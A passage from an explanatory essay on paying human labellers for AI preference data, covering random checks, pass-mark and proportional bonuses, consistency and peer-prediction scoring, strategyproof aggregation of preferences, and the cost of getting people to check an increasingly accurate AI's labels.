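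The essay proposes judging each task with a small probability e, an idea it credits to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If the judge decides a task deserves a reward r, the buyer pays r/e. Unjudged tasks earn nothing. The contributor's expected payment is e × r/e = r, the same as if the buyer had judged every task.

Suppose that careful work deserves $6 and the buyer judges one task in ten. The contributor gets $60 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The variance of the payment is

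r²/e − r² = r²(1/e − 1) = 36 × 9 = 324,

so the standard deviation is $18, three times the average payment. If each judgement costs $5, the buyer spends 50 cents per task on judging instead of $5, and the contributors bear the extra risk. A contributor who does ten careful tasks has a 35% chance of earning nothing. Over 100 tasks, the average total is $600 with a standard deviation of $180, and over 1,000 tasks it is $6,000 with a standard deviation of about $570.

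Much of this risk comes from chance variation in how many tasks the buyer judges, which the buyer can remove by judging exactly ten tasks out of every 100. A contributor whose work is always good then receives exactly $600. If five of the 100 tasks are bad and deserve no pay, the payment averages $570 with a standard deviation of about $39, compared with about $175 when the buyer decides separately whether to judge each task.

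Another way to reduce the risk, suggested by Ought, is to train a model on the judged tasks and pay for the others according to its predictions. The model could use the contributor's record and other people's ratings. But contributors will learn what raises its predictions. If long comments have tended to be good, for example, people will start writing long, poor ones.

Scaled payments also make dishonest judging more tempting. A buyer who owes $60 for a task worth $10 gains much more by calling it bad than a buyer who owes $6. Random judging therefore works best when someone other than the buyer judges the work, or when the buyer must pay out a fixed total and can only decide how to divide it.

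### All-or-nothing pay and pay in proportion

Under the rule for the batch of 20, the buyer pays everything or nothing. The buyer could instead pay in proportion to the share of known answers that the labeller gets right, which economists call a linear contract. Reading a label costs the labeller $5 more than guessing and raises the chance of a right answer by 45 percentage points. Each right answer must therefore add at least $5/0.45, or $11.11, to the payment, which comes to $222 for a batch of 20. The buyer would then deduct $91 from the payment for every batch, so that a careful labeller still earns $120 on average.

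| Known answers right, out of three | All-or-nothing payment | Proportional payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $140 | $131 |
| 2 | $0 | $57 |
| 1 | $0 | −$17 |
| 0 | $0 | −$91 |

A careful labeller's payment has a standard deviation of $49 under the all-or-nothing rule and $28 under the proportional one, so labellers who dislike risk would accept less money under the proportional rule.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare these two forms of payment when the buyer checks many labels. In their model, the labeller chooses what share of the items to read carefully and labels the rest at random. The buyer cannot see this choice and pays according to n checked labels. They measure each payment rule by its shortfall, which is how much less the buyer gains than it would if it could see the labeller's effort.

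The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with all-or-nothing pay and 1/n with proportional pay, and the paper proves that no payment rule can make it shrink faster than 1/n. A buyer who starts with 100 checks and wants to halve the shortfall needs 200 checks with proportional pay and about 320 with all-or-nothing pay. Increasing the number of checks to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to a hundredth of its starting size with proportional pay, but only to about a fourteenth with all-or-nothing pay.

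These results seem to contradict the earlier paper *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023), which found that the shortfall from all-or-nothing pay shrinks exponentially as the number of checks grows, and that proportional pay does much worse. That paper assumed that workers choose from a limited list of actions, whereas Liu and colleagues let labellers choose any level of effort.

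Suppose that the buyer has 100 items with known answers and pays a bonus for getting at least 75 right. A careful labeller who reads every item would practically never fail, and one who guesses every answer would pass less than once in a million attempts. But a labeller who reads 80% of the items and guesses the rest gets 86 right on average and still passes about 99.9% of the time. Labellers can therefore save a fifth of their effort with almost no risk of losing the bonus.

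More checks measure work more accurately, so labellers who know how accurate the measurement will be can aim closer to the pass mark. The buyer can raise the mark to get more effort, but careful labellers then fail more often by chance and need higher pay to accept the risk. The shortfall therefore shrinks slowly. Assuming that labellers can vary their effort continuously seems more realistic for this work, since a person can easily skim every fifth item.

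The two models also lead to different advice about the pass mark. Frick and colleagues recommend making it as lenient as possible without making carelessness worthwhile, because with many checks the main loss comes from careful workers who fail. They cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers receive one. But when labellers can adjust their effort gradually, they can work out from a lenient mark how much they can skip.

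Proportional pay has a practical weakness that does not show up in the formulas for large n. Shah and Zhou point out that labelling platforms let buyers pay workers but not fine them, so the buyer could not collect the negative amounts in the table. If the buyer paid nothing in those cases, a guesser would make about $18 on each batch of 20, while a careful labeller would make almost nothing. Spreading 30 known answers over 200 labels reduces the problem, because a guesser would seldom do badly enough to owe much. Guessing would then make about $18 for all 200 labels, and the buyer could eliminate that gain with a slightly steeper rate.

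All-or-nothing pay therefore suits a buyer who has only a few known answers per payment, while proportional pay suits one who can combine the results of dozens of checks. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on golden questions that a pass mark also gives the buyer more direct control over how much effort labellers make. If labellers don't mind risk and the buyer can set the fixed part of the payment freely, one check is enough under proportional pay, and adding more makes no difference.

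Preference labels can require many checks. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell reliably whether a labeller was reading almost everything or skipping a tenth or a fifth of the items. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, the experts could almost do the labelling themselves. Fewer checks are enough when one reply is clearly better in most of the pairs.

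### Experiments with bonuses

The most detailed evidence on paying crowd workers by result is more than ten years old. In the 2015 spelling experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers a $1 bonus, on top of 50 cents, if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes than those offered no bonus. Giving everyone the extra dollar had the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker. The conditional bonus brought the cost to only 97 cents per worker because about half of them earned it.

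The exact pass mark mattered little between 25% and 75%. Workers found about 1.1 more mistakes than those without a bonus when the mark was 25%, and 1.2 more when it was 75%. A mark of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up. Another group could earn the bonus by finding five mistakes, which was about the same standard as 25%, since each article contained 20. They found 1.9 fewer mistakes than the 25% group, and fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers given a percentage may have aimed higher to be safe because they did not know exactly how many mistakes they needed to find. This explanation is uncertain, because the five-mistake group did not stop reading any earlier.

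The size of the bonus mattered more. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by Shaw and others found almost no benefit from a bonus of 3 cents on top of 30. They also cite an experiment in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly when offered a very small bonus than when offered none.

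The bonus worked better still when workers compared pairs of images. Those who could earn an extra dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right did better than workers paid a flat $1.50. In a handwriting task, workers transcribed two images and knew the buyer would grade one of them, but didn't know which. The bonus had no clear effect on overall accuracy, since people without it already got 95% of the words right. On the harder image, accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93.5%.

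Newer evidence is more limited but consistent with this. *ChatBench* (2025) describes two pilot studies on Prolific, in which people answered questions alone or with an AI's help. Only the second paid a small bonus for each right answer. Average accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. The researchers had worried that the bonus would encourage people to look up answers, but saw no evidence of this. The improvement was small, and because the pilots were separate, differences between the participants may explain part of it.

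*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not lead directly to better work and recommends testing a bonus in a pilot study first. A buyer of labels could run such a pilot by hiding the same known-answer questions in every batch and offering the bonus to a random half of the labellers. If both halves are equally accurate, the bonus is not worth paying.

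## Paying for preference labels that have no correct answer

A question with a known answer is a fair test only if nearly every careful labeller would give that answer, and many preference questions have no such answer. Suppose a buyer hides three test questions on which 90% of careful labellers prefer the warmer of two replies, and pays only those who choose it every time. If the other 10% consistently prefer brisk replies, they always fail. Someone who guesses at random passes 12.5% of the time, so the test rejects careful people with an unusual taste more often than people who don't read the replies.

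The test also changes what the model learns. If 90% of labels favour the warm reply, a reward model scores it about 2.2 points higher. If the buyer discards the work of everyone who failed the test, all the remaining careful labels favour the warm reply, and the model learns that nobody likes brisk replies.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the labellers' job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible jobs (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels). Labellers may apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what people in general think. Or they may have some authority over how the model behaves, as representatives of the public. Known answers written by the developer suit labellers who apply its standards, but not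 those who report or represent a range of opinion. Coyne argues that measures of agreement between labellers are also inappropriate for the latter group.

### How often careful people disagree

If a share p of people prefer the first of two replies, two careful labellers chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree about 90% of the time if 95% of people prefer the same reply, and 68% if 80% do. When opinion splits 60 to 40, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if both guessed.

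Liu and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 that found "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets. If each label independently has at least a 20% chance of differing from the usual answer, two labels on the same item match at most about 68% of the time. The noise rate includes both careless mistakes and honest minority views, and it depends heavily on which replies the buyer chooses to compare. In one dataset that Liu and colleagues examined, most pairs were close to an even split, while in another most had a clear favourite.

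### Answers without an opinion behind them

People sometimes answer a question they have no opinion on, and survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave ratings on a 100-point scale. They found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates confusion because more than half of its pairs contained prompts that should get different ratings. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29% of the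 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

In PRISM, some people rated the same reply more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases with a gap of at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, like the greeting, and 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion, and the rest looked like misreadings of the task. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

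On PluriHarms prompts, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

It is unclear which verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Filtering may also have removed people with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the trained model. They also accept that when one reply is clearly better than the other, many choices reflect stable preferences.

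Paying more may persuade labellers to read carefully, but it can't give them an opinion about a greeting if they have none. A buyer could let them answer "no preference", as survey designers do, but if that answer pays as much as any other, careless labellers will choose it every time. Screening applicants wouldn't help much either. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the buyer has to look for it in the labels themselves.

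Consistency is a limited measure of quality because two labellers can each be consistent while interpreting the same instruction differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the buyer will attribute their disagreement to taste when the cause is a vague instruction. Rewriting the instruction is cheaper than paying either labeller more.

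### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose showing labellers some items twice and checking whether their answers match. As in their model of bonus pay, a labeller reads a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. Random picks match half the time. Careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The overall share of repeated items with matching answers is therefore

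1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

Suppose careful people change their answer on 5% of repeats, so that δ is 0.1. A labeller who reads everything gives the same answer on a repeat 95% of the time, one who skips a fifth of the items 86%, and one who reads nothing 50%. The buyer can estimate how much each person reads from this match rate without deciding which reply is better, so a careful labeller with unusual taste does as well as any other careful labeller.

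Checking a labeller against an expert gives a weaker signal because the two may honestly disagree. The labeller matches the expert with probability 1/2 + cη/2, where η is the share of items the labeller reads and c measures how strongly the two lean the same way. If both have an 80% chance of preferring the more popular reply, c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.36. A labeller who reads everything then matches the expert 68% of the time, and one who skips a fifth of the items matches 64% of the time. The buyer needs about 110 repeated items or 1,900 expert checks to tell these two labellers apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The earlier estimate of 100 to 500 expert checks was a best case, in which the inspector knows how the public would split on every item.

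Repetition needs fewer checks than expert review when 1 − δ is greater than c. Expert review can do better when most pairs have a clear favourite. If the labeller and the expert each have a 95% chance of choosing the popular reply, c rises to 0.81, and expert review needs fewer checks if careful people change their answer on more than 9.5% of repeats. The ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied suggest this could happen, although people probably change their minds less often when choosing between two replies than when picking a number from 0 to 100.

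The buyer also has to know δ. Suppose it assumes that careful people change 5% of their answers, but they actually change 15%. A labeller who reads everything then matches 85% of the time and appears to skip more than a fifth of the items. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by calculation, using preference probabilities from real datasets and assumed values of δ. A buyer could estimate δ by asking a few trusted labellers to repeat some of their work.

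A labeller can easily beat the test, because it relies on careless people picking at random. Someone who always chooses the left-hand reply gives matching answers every time. The buyer can prevent this by swapping the two replies on the second showing, but someone who always chooses the longer reply would still pass, as would someone who gives every item to an AI that answers consistently. A few known-answer questions in which the longer reply is plainly worse would catch people who choose by length. The buyer also has to space the repeats widely, since labellers who recognise an item can copy their earlier answer.

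### Paying labellers for matching each other

Peer prediction is a way to pay for reports based on how they statistically relate to other people's reports, without knowing the true answer. The simplest version pays two labellers whenever they agree. But if both can earn the full amount by always choosing the left-hand reply, they have no reason to read the replies.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier rule, correlated agreement, that removes this reward. It pays labellers when their answers on the same item match and deducts money when one labeller's answer on an item matches the other's answers on different items. In the table, two labellers each compare the same six pairs of replies, and the buyer randomly chooses which reply in each pair goes on the left. The penalty on each item is the share of labeller 2's answers on the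 other five items that match labeller 1's answer on that item.

| Item | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Bonus for a match | Penalty | Labeller 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Left | Left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Left | Left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Right | Right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Right | Left | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

On item 1, both labellers choose left, so labeller 1 gets a bonus of 1. Labeller 2 also chooses left on three of the other five items, so the penalty is 0.6 and labeller 1 scores 0.4. Agreeing on right earns more than agreeing on left because labeller 2 chooses right less often, so a chance match is less likely. Labeller 1's scores on the six items add up to 2.4.

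The next table shows what labeller 1 would earn at $1 per match and at $1 per point under the new rule.

| Behaviour | Pay for plain agreement | Pay under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | $5 | $2.40 |
| Labeller 1 always chooses left, labeller 2 reads | $4 | $0 |
| Labeller 1 reads, labeller 2 always chooses left | $3 | $0 |
| Both always choose left | $6 | $0 |

Labelers who are paid only for agreeing with each other can earn the most by all choosing the same side without reading. The buyer can prevent this by paying a bonus when two labelers agree on the same item and subtracting a penalty when their answers match across different items. Two people who always choose left agree just as often across different items as on the same one, so the penalty cancels their bonus. The buyer can then raise the rate per point until careful work earns enough to make up for the effort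 of reading.

The bad outcome is still possible under the rule. If labeller 2 always chooses left, labeller 1 earns nothing whether or not they read, so they may as well not read. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because neither labeller gains by changing their behaviour alone and the buyer learns nothing from the answers. The rule is still an improvement, because labellers now earn less in this equilibrium than they would if everybody read.

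Labellers can still earn money by agreeing on a shortcut whose answer varies from item to item. Suppose both always choose the longer reply, which is on the left three times out of six. Their answers match on every item but only 40% of the time across different items, so each earns $3.60, more than they would by reading carefully. If the buyer recorded the answers as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "left" and "right", this shortcut would earn nothing. Labellers could then switch to another visible feature, such as which reply has more bullet points.

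The rule also assumes that labellers' own opinions help predict other people's. A labeller who prefers a reply and knows nothing else has reason to think a peer is more likely to prefer it too, so does best by reporting honestly. This fails for people who know that their taste is unusual. Suppose 80% of labellers always want warm replies, 20% always want brisk ones, and the warm reply appears equally often on each side. Careful labellers in the majority would average about 0.3 per item, and those in the minority about −0.3. The minority would earn more by reporting the opposite of what they think. Paying people for matching others with similar tastes would solve this, but the buyer would first have to find out which labellers have similar tastes.

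### Learning how large the bonus should be

A buyer with a good scoring rule still doesn't know how much to pay per point to persuade labellers to read the tasks. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2016) combines a similar rule with a posted price. Each labeller gets a base payment for every task, plus the score multiplied by an announced bonus. The buyer tries different bonuses and learns from the answers which one works best.

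The buyer can infer accuracy from how often labellers match. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = 1/2 + √(2 × match rate − 1)/2.

Suppose labellers match 68% of the time with a $1 bonus and 82% of the time with a $2 bonus, which implies accuracies of 80% and 90%. If left and right are equally common, two labels on different items match half the time. Subtracting that half gives average scores of 0.18 and 0.32, so the buyer pays an average bonus of 18 cents or 64 cents per label on top of the base payment. The larger bonus is worth offering if the extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth at least 46 cents per label.

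Labellers who expect to return might hold back effort when bonuses are low so that the buyer offers more later. Liu and Chen divide the labellers into two groups and set each group's bonus from the other group's answers, so labellers can't raise their own future pay by slacking. They can still collude, for example by choosing one option on odd-numbered tasks and the other on even-numbered ones, which earns the highest possible score. Liu and Chen therefore suggest assigning tasks at random and shuffling the task numbers.

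The total loss from not knowing the best bonus provably grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and the buyer needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve it. It is an equilibrium for labellers to read when doing so takes little enough effort and then report honestly, and they earn no more in any other equilibrium. They earn the same in one other, where everybody makes the effort and then reports the opposite of what they think.

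The proof assumes two options, a true answer for every task, and labellers who are all equally accurate when they make the same effort. For preference labels, the true answer would have to be the reply most people prefer. "Accuracy" then measures how often a labeller sides with the majority, and a low match rate may mean that people are reading carefully and disagreeing. A buyer who mistook this for low effort might keep raising the bonus for no benefit. Liu and Chen also show how to estimate each labeller's accuracy separately in a large crowd, but this method also counts minority opinions as errors. They report no results from real labellers.

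### Bonuses with a pass mark

Most peer prediction rules ensure only that honesty earns the most on average, which makes it the best choice for people who value each extra dollar equally. But buyers often prefer to pay a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, and then labellers care about their chance of passing rather than their average score. Suppose a buyer pays the bonus to everyone whose correlated agreement score is zero or higher. A labeller who always chooses the left option scores exactly zero and is sure to get the bonus. A careful labeller usually scores higher but sometimes falls below zero by chance, so reading carefully makes the bonus less certain.

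Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which honest reporting gives labellers the best chance of reaching any given pass mark. This property, called stochastic dominance, makes honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk. This still depends on the other labellers being honest.

One way to get this property is to pay by lottery, with the score setting the chance of winning. If scores range from −1 to 1, a labeller with a score of 0.4 gets a 70% chance of a fixed prize. Honest reporting maximises the average score, so it also maximises the chance of winning. But a single draw discards much of what the buyer has learned from a long batch of work, and a careful labeller may well lose. Holding a separate draw for each small group of items recovers part of the lost precision.

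Zhang and colleagues propose a different rule, enforced agreement, for questions with two options. The buyer decides in advance how many answers of each kind to count, for example three lefts and three rights in a batch of six. If a labeller chooses left more than three times, the buyer picks the extra lefts at random and changes them to right before scoring, then pays for plain agreement. In the earlier example, labeller 1 chose each side three times when reading carefully, so the buyer changes nothing and counts five matches. If labeller 1 always chose left, the buyer would change three answers at random, leaving an average of three matches. The buyer uses the altered answers only for scoring and can train on the originals.

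The guarantee requires that labellers' answers be positively related, so that when one labeller chooses left, the other is more likely to choose left too. It does not cover questions with more than two options. Like the other rules, this one gives people who know their taste is in the minority a reason to lie.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules in simulations, using patterns of agreement between labellers from two real datasets, one on whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis and the other on the mood of tweets. In one test, 50 simulated labellers each did 50 tasks from the first dataset, and the buyer set a pass mark that the top quarter would exceed. Enforced agreement needed the lowest total payment to get a given level of effort, and its advantage over the usual method, paying in proportion to the score, grew as the buyer demanded more effort. This shows that the rule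 can measure effort more precisely than the other rules. The simulations did not test whether real labellers would understand it, or trust a buyer who changes their answers before scoring them.

### Comparisons by unpaid users

Developers can also get preference labels without paying for them. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two replies to their own question and asks which is better. Users know better than a hired labeller what they wanted, but they have little reason to choose carefully. The developer also can't easily check whether they did by hiding questions with known answers among their prompts or asking them to judge the same replies twice.

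Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two replies with models of unequal strength. Careful users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless users choose each about equally. If careful users prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user who pays attention with probability η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ at 74%, someone who always pays attention chooses the stronger model about 37 times in 50 comparisons. Someone who never pays attention chooses it about 25 times, and someone who pays attention half the time chooses it about 31 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then how attentive each user is likely to be. The developer trains only on answers from users who seem attentive enough.

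The method requires an estimate of μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive to two models of similar quality, or attentive only a fifth of the time to two models where one always wins. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for all users. A user who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, or who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would therefore look careless.

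Cai and Li tested the idea on simulated users. Most of their experiments had 400 users, who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model stood in for the judgement of an attentive user. They trained a model either on all the answers or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its replies beat those of the model before training. Across two sets of prompts and two assumptions about how attentive users are, filtering raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. The table shows how the benefit depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the replies users compared.

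| How often attentive users prefer the stronger model | Win rate with all users | Win rate after filtering | Win rate if the developer knew who was attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, users' choices contain no information about how attentive they are, so filtering doesn't help. A very large gap makes careless users easy to spot, but it means showing users a bad reply and can make the comparisons less useful for training. Every simulated attentive user had the same preferences as one reward model, so the test could not show what happens to honest users who disagree with the majority.

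### Labellers who want to steer the model

All the methods so far assume that a labeller's only temptation is to save effort. Some labellers may care about how the finished model behaves, for example because they want it to favour a political party or their employer's products. They have reason to read carefully, and they can pass the consistency test by giving the same dishonest answer whenever an item reappears. Peer prediction would reduce their pay if their peers disagreed, but they may think the influence is worth the loss.

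Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a labeller gains by lying. Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Reply A has half a unit of each. Reply B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the model to produce A. Suppose instead that the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears to be worth nothing to that labeller, and its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the developer chooses B. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second labeller's falls from 0.5 to zero.

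Labellers can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between two replies. Suppose a labeller slightly prefers one style and would honestly choose it 55% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.2 points. Choosing it 95% of the time raises the implied gap to 2.9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified in 2024. When a developer pools labels from people with different tastes, the result resembles a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates and higher ranks earn more points. A voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last, and labellers who understand the method can do the same.

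A developer can limit the damage by capping how many labels each person supplies. If someone whose honest labels would split evenly provides 1% of the total and always picks one side, that side's overall share moves by only half a percentage point. Twenty such people acting together could move it by ten points. The cap also gives less protection on narrow subjects where the developer has few labels.

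### What strategyproof methods give up

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit in the worst case. The proof relies on a theorem about elections by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof rule for choosing among many options must either follow one person's wishes or consider only two options fixed in advance.

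A rule that follows one labeller's wishes does worst when everyone likes a compromise almost as much as their own favourite. Suppose 100 labellers each value a different style at $1 and other people's favourites at nothing, but all of them value a plain style at 99 cents. The plain style is worth $99 in total, but the rule chooses a style worth $1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single lying labeller can, in the worst case, make the outcome of one existing method almost worthless. The labeller does this by claiming an extreme preference about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about.

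One proposed compromise uses medians. The developer estimates how much weight each labeller puts on each feature of a reply, then uses the median weight for each feature. If five labellers give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last labeller claims 50 instead, the mean jumps to 12 but the median stays at 3. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels each labeller supplies. With many labellers and enough labels from each, the outcome approaches the best possible one.

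These results assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the replies independently, for example by making them warmer without making them less detailed. The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. If three labellers give warmth no weight and two give it 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4. The proof that the median works well requires labellers' weights to be distributed so that the median and mean are close.

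Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study methods that are fully strategyproof once the developer has each person's stated preferences. In one, people vote separately on each choice the model will face, and only the direction of their preference counts, so they gain nothing by exaggerating its strength. The drawback is that a majority with weak preferences always beats a minority with strong ones. Suppose two people prefer reply A by 1 point each, and a third prefers B by 5 points. The vote selects A, although B would bring a larger total benefit. A method that added up the points would select B, but the first two people could change the result to A by exaggerating their preferences.

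Another method is random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are chosen. Minorities have influence in proportion to their numbers, but a style that 10% of people like and everyone else hates gets used 10% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can produce the same average results as the random draw, so the developer doesn't have to let one person decide everything.

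A buyer could also discourage lying by charging people according to how their reports affect others. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several such proposals, which extend the logic of the second-price auction, but they think these payments are often impractical. Labelling platforms also generally don't let buyers charge workers.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) accepts some risk of dishonest labels in return for a fairer result. Its method aims to give each group of labellers influence in proportion to its size. The paper assumes that a group cares only about how often the model produces its favourite reply. A group then does best by naming its true favourite, though it may still gain by misreporting how it ranks the other replies. The paper proves a limit on that gain.

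## Paying for human labels when an AI can produce them

Consistency and agreement checks catch labellers who click at random, but a labeller can pass both by submitting an AI's answers. Known-answer questions have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the buyer paid $140 for a batch of 20 labels if all three known answers were right, and a careful labeller, who was right 95% of the time, just broke even on average. If an AI is equally accurate and copying its answers costs $1 per label, a labeller who copies passes just as often and makes an average profit of $100 per batch. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the copier passes 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the careful labeller.

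The buyer can still use the labels for questions of fact, but it pays $140 for work it could have done itself for very little. When the labels are meant to show preferences, the buyer mistakes an AI's choices for what people prefer.

### Why a better AI makes checking more expensive

Many buyers show labellers an AI's suggested label and pay them to correct it. Suppose checking costs the labeller c per label and raises accuracy from a, the AI's own accuracy, to h. If the buyer pays w for each correct label, the labeller earns wh − c on average by checking and wa by accepting every suggestion. Checking is worthwhile only if

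w ≥ c / (h − a).

The table uses a checking cost of 10 cents and assumes that a labeller who checks is always right.

| How often the AI is right | Lowest pay per correct label | Buyer's cost per AI error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% | $1 | $10 |
| 95% | $2 | $40 |
| 99% | $10 | $1,000 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose each wrong label costs the buyer $100. If an AI is right 99% of the time, checking its labels saves an average of $1 per label and takes 10 cents' worth of effort, so both sides could gain. But the buyer would have to pay $10 per label for the checking, so it is better off using the AI's labels unchecked. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, some organisations may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

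Checking fewer labels doesn't reduce what the buyer pays labellers. If the buyer verifies one label in ten and pays only for those, it has to pay $100 for each correct one. Charging labellers a fixed fee would help. A labeller who paid $9.90 per label and received $10 for each correct one would keep 10 cents per label by checking the AI's answers and nothing, on average, by copying them. But labelling platforms don't let buyers charge workers, and a labeller who missed one error would owe $9.90.

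The cost falls if labellers can tell where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI makes one error per 100 labels, and the error is always among five items of a kind that labellers can recognise. The AI is right 80% of the time on those five, so the buyer can get them checked for 50 cents each, or $2.50 in total, instead of paying $1,000 for all 100.

A labeller's effort depends on how accurate they believe the AI to be, which may differ from its true accuracy. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect effort. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that participants made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement.

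### Other ways of paying for accuracy

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* extends the result to every payment rule based only on observed accuracy, including pass marks, random checks and pay for agreeing with other labellers. If p is the AI's error rate, pay in proportion to accuracy has to grow at least as fast as 1/p. Under the other rules, pay has to grow at least as fast as log(1/p) when labellers don't mind risk. Both 1/p and log(1/p) rise without limit as p approaches zero, but cutting the error rate from 20% to 1% multiplies 1/p by 20 and log(1/p) by only about 2.9.

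Paying only for work that reaches a pass mark can cost far less than proportional pay. Suppose the buyer hides 500 items with known answers among 5,000 to be labelled, and pays $504 if the labeller gets all 500 right. Checking everything costs the labeller $500 and leaves a profit of $4. Someone who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing and expects to earn about $3. Careful work is therefore slightly more profitable, and the buyer gets it for about 10 cents a label.

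If the AI improves to 99.9%, the copier passes 61% of the time and earns $306 on average for almost no work. The buyer then needs about 5,000 known answers to get the same protection. The paper's limit therefore seems to apply to a buyer who keeps the same rule as the AI improves. A buyer who keeps lengthening the test can keep the copier's expected pay low, but needs more and more known answers. Even a careful labeller who is right 99.9% of the time would lose the whole $504 in 39% of batches.

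### Planting errors for labellers to find

Only about five of those 500 known answers help the buyer, because the AI gets the other 495 right and so does anyone who copies it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes adding AI errors deliberately. The buyer turns a random share ρ of the items into sentinel tasks, in which the AI's suggestion is wrong and the buyer knows the right answer, and pays labellers a bonus b for each sentinel they correct.

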